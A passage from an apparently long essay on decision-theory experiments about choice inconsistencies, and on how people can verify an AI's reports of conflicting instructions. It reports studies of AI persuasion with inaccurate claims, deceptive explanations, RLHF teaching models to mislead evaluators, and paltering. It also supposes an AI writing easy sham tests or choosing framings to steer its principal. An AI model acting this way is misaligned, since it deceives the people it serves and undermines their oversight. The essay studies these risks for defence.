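Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves the opposite inequality. No values for the three prizes can satisfy both.

Savage persuaded himself with a picture instead of algebra. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 100 |
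| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so by Savage's *sure-thing principle* they shouldn't affect the decision. That leaves the first eleven tickets, which are identical in the two choices. Savage decided that for those tickets he would rather have the certain 100 million, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice.

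Allais replied that the other 89 tickets do matter. In the first choice, they make the 100 million certain, and a person may value certainty for its own sake.

Savage could also have removed the conflict by taking the risk both times. The sure-thing principle only requires the two answers to match, so it can't show which one was wrong. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage changed his preference by looking at the tickets in a new way, not by reasoning from the principle. He still felt drawn to his first answers afterward.

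The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa later turned this kind of reflection into a test of rationality. In his definition, which Dietrich and colleagues quote, behaviour is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Savage's first answers fail this test, but the answers of someone who hears his argument and still sides with Allais pass. The test is hard to apply in practice because someone who changes nothing because they didn't understand the argument also passes.

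### Reading the argument for the other side

The earliest experiments resembled that lunch. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a version of the problem, showed them written arguments for both pairs of answers, and then interviewed them. Many moved toward Savage's position during the interviews. But as Mongin notes, they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as attempts to persuade them.

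The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices in 1974. Before choosing again, each of their 29 subjects read an argument against their own answers. Those who had followed the sure-thing principle read Allais's case against it, and those who had broken it read Savage's case for it. In the second round, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have.

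Slovic and Tversky then asked a different group to rate the two arguments before choosing. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly followed Savage's principle. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found the same mismatch in 1979. On problems like Allais's, 10 of their 19 subjects always chose in line with Savage's theory, but on average rated its rules below the rule of preferring certainty. How people rate a rule can therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

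These groups were small, and Slovic and Tversky's subjects made only hypothetical choices. A 2024 replication in Germany had 147 subjects, who knew one of their choices would determine their pay. At first, 87 followed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. After Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. After Allais's argument, 31 of the 87 switched to his pattern and two switched to the reverse, taking the risk in the first choice and the safe option in the second. That left 86 people following the principle, one fewer than before.

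The mix of violations changed, which the total doesn't show. Before the arguments, Allais's pattern and the reverse pattern were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. Half of the 32 people persuaded by Savage's argument had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody has found a good argument for. People seem more willing to give up an inconsistency when they can't think of a reason for it.

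Some of them may have switched just to please the experimenters, but that alone would not explain why Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's 36%. In a related experiment, people switched as often when shown both arguments as when shown only the opposing one. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that a second large study, published in 2025, again found that many people kept breaking the principle after reading the case for it.

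### Asking people first which rules they want to follow

In all these experiments, the rule came from someone else. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted to confront people with rules they had chosen themselves. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, went through three stages.

In the first stage, subjects saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries worth up to $30. One rule was transitivity, which forbids preference cycles. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it determine one of their choices or to make that choice themselves. The decision could affect their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they liked.

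The list also contained *control axioms*, which stated the opposite of each sensible rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. If participants had accepted rules merely because an experimenter offered them, they would have accepted the control axioms too. Participants accepted the sensible rules about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 11%.

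In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these choices because people often break the rules on them. Subjects were no better at following the rules they had accepted than the ones they had declined. They broke accepted rules 30% of the time and declined rules 24% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

In the third stage, subjects saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, with a neutrally worded explanation that the rule implied different choices. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 violations of the sensible rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, left the inconsistency in 37% and made some other change in 3%.

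The results varied a lot by rule. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for people who accepted the opposite rule and then broke it.

| Rule | Changed choice to fit | Dropped rule | Left as it was | Changed choice to fit the opposite rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same question returns | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
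| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The inconsistencies people left unchanged are harder to interpret. Some subjects may have wanted to follow a rule in general but not in that case, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of inconsistencies unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

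A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence, the rule most closely related to Savage's principle. This time, subjects who had broken the independence rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, and subjects who had broken its opposite, the control axiom, changed theirs to fit that in 31% of cases too. Without the control, the first figure would have looked like evidence that people recognised their mistakes.

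Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave these subjects puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% and 17%). People with above-average scores did both about equally often (27% and 30%). Those who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. They may have felt more strongly about the rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or used it to settle choices they had found difficult. Simple deference could also produce this pattern.

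### The violations people recognise

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and kept people with many violations from counting more than people with few. Overall, subjects were still more likely to correct violations of the sensible rules than of the control axioms, but the difference was clear for only two of the six sensible rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

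Some of the others had little data to compare. Consistency has the highest correction rate in the table, but only 5% of subjects had accepted its opposite, so there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare it with. The lack of a significant difference there doesn't mean that people stood by their inconsistent choices.

Bayle and colleagues then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new people online. On average, subjects corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, a significant difference. The corresponding laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. The online subjects were also much less discerning about rules. Although 78% accepted the sensible rule, 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

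The three rules that people were least likely to act on all involve mixtures of lotteries. A mixture is a *compound lottery*, which has other lotteries as prizes, as when a coin toss decides whether you get to draw a ticket. To compare it with an ordinary lottery, you have to multiply the probabilities. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives don't require this calculation, so people can see a violation of either rule by looking at which options they chose. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation involving mixtures even when it is on the screen next to the rule they accepted.

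They also suggest a different explanation, that people who break the independence rule reject it. Someone has to understand a rule to reject it. An AI should respect a rejection but explain the rule more clearly if the person is confused, and unchanged choices alone don't show whether the person is rejecting the rule or confused by it.

The particular lotteries may matter as well. In two of the three transitivity questions, one option was clearly better than the others, so most violations there were probably slips, and people admit to a slip more easily than they give up a choice they had thought about.

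### Are most violations deliberate?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd control axioms because they thought these might make the ordinary rules look better than they are. They called the rules "choice assistants". People saw everything related to one rule together and could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule.

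They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random draw decides which column applies:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30. Option A gives a 42% chance of €9 and option B only 38%, so the dominance rule requires A. But someone who takes A and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret may prefer B.

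Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Across 237 people and four rules, about a quarter of cases fell into these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional. Most of the other cases involved no violation, and about 15% were ambiguous.

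Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, which left out the people most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule.

| Rule | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who first accepted the rule |
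| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. In 71% of all the cases, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed their mind. They may have had good reasons, but someone who found the rule confusing, declined it and clicked through the last stage would be counted the same way.

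The layout of the lotteries strongly affected whether people followed the dominance rule. With the layouts that showed how the two options' prizes lined up, 52% of people broke the rule at least once. Another 112 people saw each lottery's prizes listed from smallest to largest with their probabilities, and none of them broke it. The list makes A's advantage obvious but hides the possible regret. An AI that chose between these layouts could decide whether its principal saw the choice of B as a foolish error or an understandable preference.

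### Two answers side by side

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. They presented essentially the same decision in several ways, without showing the students any rules. One version showed a risky plan as two stages of chance, and another showed only the final amounts with their overall probabilities.

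If a student's answers differed, the researchers put both on one screen. The student then said whether it made sense to answer the two questions the same way or differently, and could revise either answer, both or neither. This worked even for independence, a complicated axiom, because the researchers had divided it into six simple requirements. Each requirement compared just two ways of presenting a decision, so a student could judge it without following a long chain of reasoning.

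About half of these screens showed answers that already agreed. These *placebos* measure how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the placebos. Over both sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible.

The placebos rule out aimless changes, but students may still have changed their answers to look sensible. A student who is shown two different answers and asked whether that makes sense can guess what a careful person would say. Students also got more than one chance to revise an inconsistency, which may have increased the pressure.

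Preference cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The method contributed to the drop, because students who had chosen in a cycle got the chance to rank the options, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. They could decline, but few seem to have wanted to keep the cycle.

One kind of inconsistency was as common after students had repeated opportunities to reconsider as it was before. They often chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, events that could have happened earlier but hadn't. People may see an investor's recent good or bad luck as a real reason to choose differently. The result also suggests that the students weren't just making any two answers match.

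### Why the experiments disagree

The 2024 replication counted how many people followed a principle before and after an argument, and the number did not rise. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted how people responded when their choices violated rules they had accepted, and the most common response was to correct the violation. Both results could hold for the same people, because only the first measure includes those who were consistent and became inconsistent.

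People's reactions also depend on whether they can see a reason to be inconsistent. Allais's argument and Herweg and colleagues' table of prizes both gave them a reason. Nielsen and Rehbeck's coloured circles didn't, and 82% of people in their experiment accepted branch independence, compared with 40% in Herweg and colleagues' version. The lotteries, the explanations and the other rules on the list all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap. But people can't be very committed to a principle that most of them accept in one setting and reject in another.

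There is more agreement about which inconsistencies people correct. People tended to correct violations of transitivity in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in the reanalysis and in Benjamin and colleagues' study. The exception is Herweg and colleagues' experiment, where regret gave people a reason to choose in a cycle. The evidence that people correct violations of independence is much weaker. Benjamin and colleagues divided independence into simple comparisons and found that students tended to correct violations of most of its parts, but the choices were hypothetical and the students had more time.

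### How an AI could present an inconsistency

Allais's problem can be restated with families housed instead of francs. Suppose the foundation's director chooses a project that is certain to house 100 families over one with a 10% chance of housing 500, an 89% chance of housing 100 and a 1% chance of housing none. A month later, the director chooses a project with a 10% chance of housing 500 families over one with an 11% chance of housing 100.

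An AI would do better to draw Savage's table of 100 tickets than to report that the director has violated the independence axiom, because few directors would know how to check that claim. The probabilities are already worked out in the table, so the director can see without multiplying anything that the two decisions differ only in the last column.

The AI should then ask whether the last column ought to matter, and give Allais's reason for thinking it might. The director may feel that guaranteed homes for 100 families are worth more than the probabilities alone would justify. Leaving this reason out would make a correction more likely, but the correction would tell the AI less about what the director wants. Including it seems to reduce corrections only slightly, since people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the opposing one.

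The director also has to say whether they accept the rule, because the AI can't infer this from their behaviour. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people broke the rules they wanted to follow about as often as the rules they didn't want to follow. As with the list of wishes, the AI should ask about the rule before mentioning the conflict. But people who accept a rule in the abstract may not foresee what it requires, so the AI should ask again when it shows the director the two decisions.

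A yes to the abstract question is weak evidence by itself, because half of Bayle and colleagues' online subjects accepted a rule that made little sense. The AI could ask about the opposite rule at another time. If the director accepts that too, they probably didn't understand one of the questions.

The screen for making changes should give equal prominence to changing either decision, dropping the rule and leaving everything alone. If the director leaves everything alone, the AI should ask why instead of recording that the director considered the conflict and decided against a change. The answer might be "I don't see the problem", "I see it and don't mind" or "I'll look at this tomorrow", and these experiments would have counted all three as no change. The AI should also avoid sending many inconsistencies at once, since people who had many to deal with seemed to stop revising them.

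### How far gambles resemble instructions

No AI pointed out the inconsistencies in these experiments, and most of the laboratory subjects were students. They had made their choices shortly beforehand, often for small sums, and were not particularly attached to those choices. Changing one took a few seconds. The director's quotas may reflect years of experience and promises to other people, so the director will probably give them up less readily than a student gives up a choice of lottery. The director may also know the reason for each quota, which would make it easier to decide which one to change.

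The kind of conflict matters even more. Someone who takes Allais's side can keep both answers and receive the gambles they chose, but no budget meets all four of the foundation director's instructions. If the director leaves them unchanged, the AI will still have to break one. Evidence that people stand by inconsistent choices between gambles therefore applies best to preferences that an AI has inferred from separate choices, and to rules of rationality that a person is free to reject. It doesn't mean that people would ignore quotas adding up to 105%.

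The experimenters also had no interest in which answer their subjects changed, whereas an AI might.

Finally, every inconsistency people were shown in these experiments was real. The control axioms came closest to testing whether people would accept a bad reason to change their choices, but even there the subjects had broken the rule they were shown. They could have made the same correction whether they compared the rule with their choices or just believed what they read on the screen.

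## Telling verification from persuasion

False claims can show whether people verify what an AI tells them or are merely persuaded by it. People who check the claims will reject most of the false ones, while people swayed by a confident tone or a lot of detail will accept them along with the true ones.

### Explanations that convince without being right

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

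The most effective of the models' eight strategies was to give people facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

The researchers then used a language model with web search to judge the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when they relied on facts. With that strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A typical conversation using the fact-based strategy therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of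 about two.

The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
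| Telling Llama 3.1 to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones didn't help. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of persuasion, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

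Few people could check 25 claims in that time. The foundation's minimal conflicting set contains only four claims about the director's wishes, a spending limit and a sum. If an AI added twenty facts about regional poverty and charity finance, the report would probably be more convincing and harder to check.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations. Such conversations can also change opinions about candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

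*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared honest and deceptive explanations. Its 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise each rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong.

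A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because someone who already leans toward the truth has more room to move away from it than toward it.

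People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. But people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support its verdict, so at least some of them noticed bad reasoning. For true headlines, invalid reasoning made no significant difference to belief.

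### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If people can't tell good answers from bad ones, this training could teach a model to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic scores meant to stand in for human ratings. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

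After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

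Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this result considerably in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model scoring the answers didn't see the stories. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound correct instead. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading answers.

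*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar problem in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, but on a test about a marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. It also *paltered* more, which means it misled people with true statements. An AI would be paltering if it accurately quoted most of the director's email but left out "For the auditors".

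### When evidence changes minds

The best evidence that people respond to good reasons comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence chosen for each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Psychologists had often argued that facts would hardly affect these beliefs because they meet emotional needs.

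*Just the facts* reports a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people in which researchers varied the conversations in eight ways. The conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories after most of the changes, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than how the AI presented it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether believers were just deferring to a machine. In their experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, extended this work to theories about events still in progress.

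This is encouraging for the foundation, since a director strongly attached to the schools quota might still change their mind when shown a good reason. But people can respond to evidence without checking it. A believer who hears ten unfamiliar facts from a chatbot usually has to take most of them on trust, and might have found ten false ones just as convincing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same technology can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

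### When people check

People who accept an AI's wrong answers are *over-relying* on it. Many researchers hoped that explanations would prevent this, but in most experiments they didn't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort, so an explanation helps only if checking it is much easier than doing the task without it.

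A simple formula captures the main idea. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the director thinks that one conflict report in 50 is false, and that acting on a false one would waste ten hours. A check that always finds the error is then worth up to 12 minutes. If only one report in 1,000 is false, it is worth 36 seconds. As an AI becomes more reliable, sensible people will therefore check it less, unless checking becomes cheaper too.

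Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in about a fifth of the mazes. Its explanation was the path it had taken, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting this path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where finding the way alone took a lot of effort, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help in mazes of any size, because following them was about as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

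In the clearest version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but that is a small group, and the software had in effect found the error for them. An AI trying to hide a mistake wouldn't colour it blue, so a separate checker would have to do that.

Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that checking an explanation is rarely much easier than doing the task itself. The report of the foundation's conflict is an exception, because it saves the director from searching 4,083 possible groups of instructions. Checking the attribution takes more work because the director has to find and read old emails. Links to those emails would probably encourage checking more than a better-written explanation would.

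The formula also explains why a group may check less than it should. If three trustees receive the same report, each may reasonably assume that another will check it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that a whole community's standards can fall in this way even when each person's decision to delegate is sensible.

### Success without checking

People can also do well with an AI's help without catching it in a mistake. In a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that people could supervise a system that knew more than they did.

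Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the part of the experiment that tested factual knowledge. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. If they guess the rest, they will get about 55 right. Suppose also that the model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person keeps their own 40 answers and takes the model's answers to the other 60, 42 of those will be right, for a total of 82. That is more than the person's 55 or the model's 70, even though the person hasn't examined any of the model's arguments.

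In the transcripts, people sent the model 4.5 messages on average for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full.

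A director using this strategy would reject any wish they clearly remember not having and accept the rest of the report. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

Besides the experiment with arguments for both answers, Recchia and colleagues ran a longer one that gave people time to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two options. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them evaluate its answer.

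The list made no significant difference. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, and neither group did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right.

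These people had worked for 20 minutes, so effort alone doesn't show that someone has verified a claim. Many had looked for facts that agreed with the answer, and a wrong answer usually agrees with plenty of facts. GPT-4's list didn't direct them to the weak points either. For the questions it had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. A director who opens only the emails an AI recommends could miss the weak points for the same reason.

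### Testing with sham conflicts

A *sham conflict* is a false claim of conflict used to test whether people check such claims. An experimenter mixes sham conflicts with real ones, presents them all in the same way, and records how often people accept each kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues' wrong exits served the same purpose.

The useful figure is the *likelihood ratio*, the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the acceptance rate for shams. A trustee who accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of shams has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. A more demanding trustee who accepts 75% of true claims and 10% of shams has a ratio of 7.5. Someone who accepts everything has a ratio of 1.

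By Bayes' rule, a trustee's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by this ratio. If the odds start even (1 to 1), the lenient trustee's acceptance raises them to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. The demanding trustee's acceptance raises them to 7.5 to 1, or 7.5 / 8.5 = 88%. The result also depends on how reliable the AI was to begin with.

| Chance that the claim is true beforehand | After the lenient trustee accepts | After the demanding trustee accepts |
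| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

The lenient trustee accepts more of the real conflicts, but a yes from the demanding trustee is much better evidence that a conflict is real. Their rejections are about equally informative. If the probability that a conflict is real starts at 50%, a no from the lenient trustee lowers it to 20%, and a no from the demanding one lowers it to 22%.

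In practice, people may accept right answers only a little more often than wrong ones. In the debate experiment on COVID-19, judges with a single adviser accepted about 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.3.

A single principal will rarely see enough shams for a precise estimate. Even if the director rejects five in a row, someone who accepts 45% of shams would do the same one time in 20. The test is therefore better for comparing kinds of explanation. A developer could show hundreds of people the same claims as a numbered list, a map or a debate, and find out which format gives the highest ratio. Testing individual principals is still useful for finding people who accept nearly everything.

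### Which false claims to use

A conflict claim can be false in its attribution, its derivation or its consistency requirement, and a person may be good at checking only one of these. The test should include false claims of all three kinds and report the results for each kind separately.

| False part | Sham report to the director | How to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation | The quotas for the North and schools conflict, because no grant may count toward both. | They need only 75% of the budget. |
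| Attribution | The four instructions conflict. (The report leaves out "For the auditors".) | Open the email about the audit. |
| Consistency requirement | You funded a school in March and refused a similar one in October, so your decisions are inconsistent. | Less money was left in October, and no rule required the same decision. |

The absurd rules in the gambling experiments, or control axioms, were an early version of the third kind.

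False attributions may be the hardest to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed it all four times. Many then gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

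The director presumably cares more about the foundation's quotas than Wu's participants cared about two chatbot answers. But in earlier work that Wu cites, people noticed only between a third and a half of such swaps when the subject was their moral or political attitudes, and at that rate many false attributions would still get through. A person may check every sum correctly and still accept a conflict between wishes they never had, so memory is a poor substitute for the original email.

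The shams should also resemble the true claims in everything but truth. If they are shorter or vaguer, people can reject them without checking. Danry and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the length, tone, reading difficulty and subjectivity of their honest and deceptive explanations. The best shams may be real mistakes by AI systems, such as the eight reported conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec that human reviewers rejected. If the shams are easier to spot than the AI's real errors, the likelihood ratio will be too high.

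Whoever prepares the test also has to know which claims are false. Danry and colleagues got this wrong in one of their printed examples, which treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who correctly believed this explanation would have counted as misled. For sham conflicts, the person preparing the test can use a solver to confirm that the recorded wishes are compatible, and can check the principal's emails to confirm what the principal asked for.

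The AI that reports the real conflicts shouldn't also write the sham ones. It could make the shams easy to reject so that its principal looks like a careful checker, and people would then place too much trust in the principal's acceptance of its other claims.

### Other probes

The AI or an experimenter can ask the principal to use the explanation, rather than present them with a false conflict. They could ask which single instruction the principal could withdraw to end the conflict. For the foundation's original twelve, any of the four in the minimal set is a correct answer, so someone can answer correctly by copying a name from the report. A better question is how far the schools quota would have to fall if everything else stayed the same. The answer is 30%, and the director needs the sum to find it. The options should include "there is no conflict", because otherwise the question assumes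 that the report is right.

These questions test whether someone understands the derivation, but not whether they checked the attribution. A director who never noticed the missing words about the auditors would also answer 30%.

An experimenter can also plant a faulty step in the proof of a real conflict. In the earlier example with four jobs and two machines, the second step shows that job C starts at hour 3 or later. If the experimenter changed this to hour 4, the jobs would still conflict, but the step wouldn't follow. Someone who reads only the conclusion will miss the fault, while someone who checks three randomly chosen steps of a twelve-step proof will find a single planted fault a quarter of the time.

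Someone who finds a fault planted in an explanation has examined that step, but they might still overlook a missing premise. People who know there is a fault also search harder than they normally would, so it's better to plant faults in only some of the explanations and ask the same neutral question about all of them, such as whether each step follows.

Another test is to have the same AI report that the four instructions conflict, then argue equally hard that they don't. If the director finds each case convincing when reading it alone, their acceptance probably depends on how well the AI argues. When the AI claims to have derived the conflict from the instructions, the director can check which case is right by asking for a budget that meets all four. If the instructions do conflict, every budget the AI offers will break at least one.

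This works less well for the consistency requirement. There may be good reasons both for and against a rule, and in the 2024 German experiment, arguments on both sides of Savage's principle changed people's choices. A director who finds both cases persuasive may have fully understood them. The AI could also make a weak case for the reverse, which would make its original claim look stronger than it is.

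### Do sham conflicts deceive the principal?

An AI that tells its principal something false to test them seems to be doing what the test is meant to prevent. It could also damage trust, because a director who discovers that the AI invented last month's conflict may wonder what else it has invented.

Prior consent answers most of this objection. The director can agree at the start that, say, one report in ten will be a sham, without knowing which. Recchia and colleagues similarly told participants that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", whereas Danry and colleagues revealed the deception only at the end. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails often announce the practice in advance, and it still works because nobody knows which email is fake.

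People who have agreed to the test will probably check more than they otherwise would, so a one-off experiment would make them look more careful than they are. In regular use, the extra checking is helpful. People have little reason to check an AI's real reports when these are almost always right, and occasional sham reports give them a reason to.

Shams also take up the director's time, and may make the director suspicious enough to reject real conflicts. The demanding trustee in the example rejects a quarter of them. The director should therefore learn the truth soon after each decision, and get another look at any real conflict they rejected. No instruction should change until then, so that the foundation can lose only time to a sham.

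Consent is a weaker answer when the test falsely attributes a view to someone. Wu cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly defended a reversed political attitude later shifted their voting intentions toward it. A director who spends a week believing that they once wanted less money for schools might start to want less. For such claims, the test should use an invented foundation's records or reveal the truth as soon as the director has answered.

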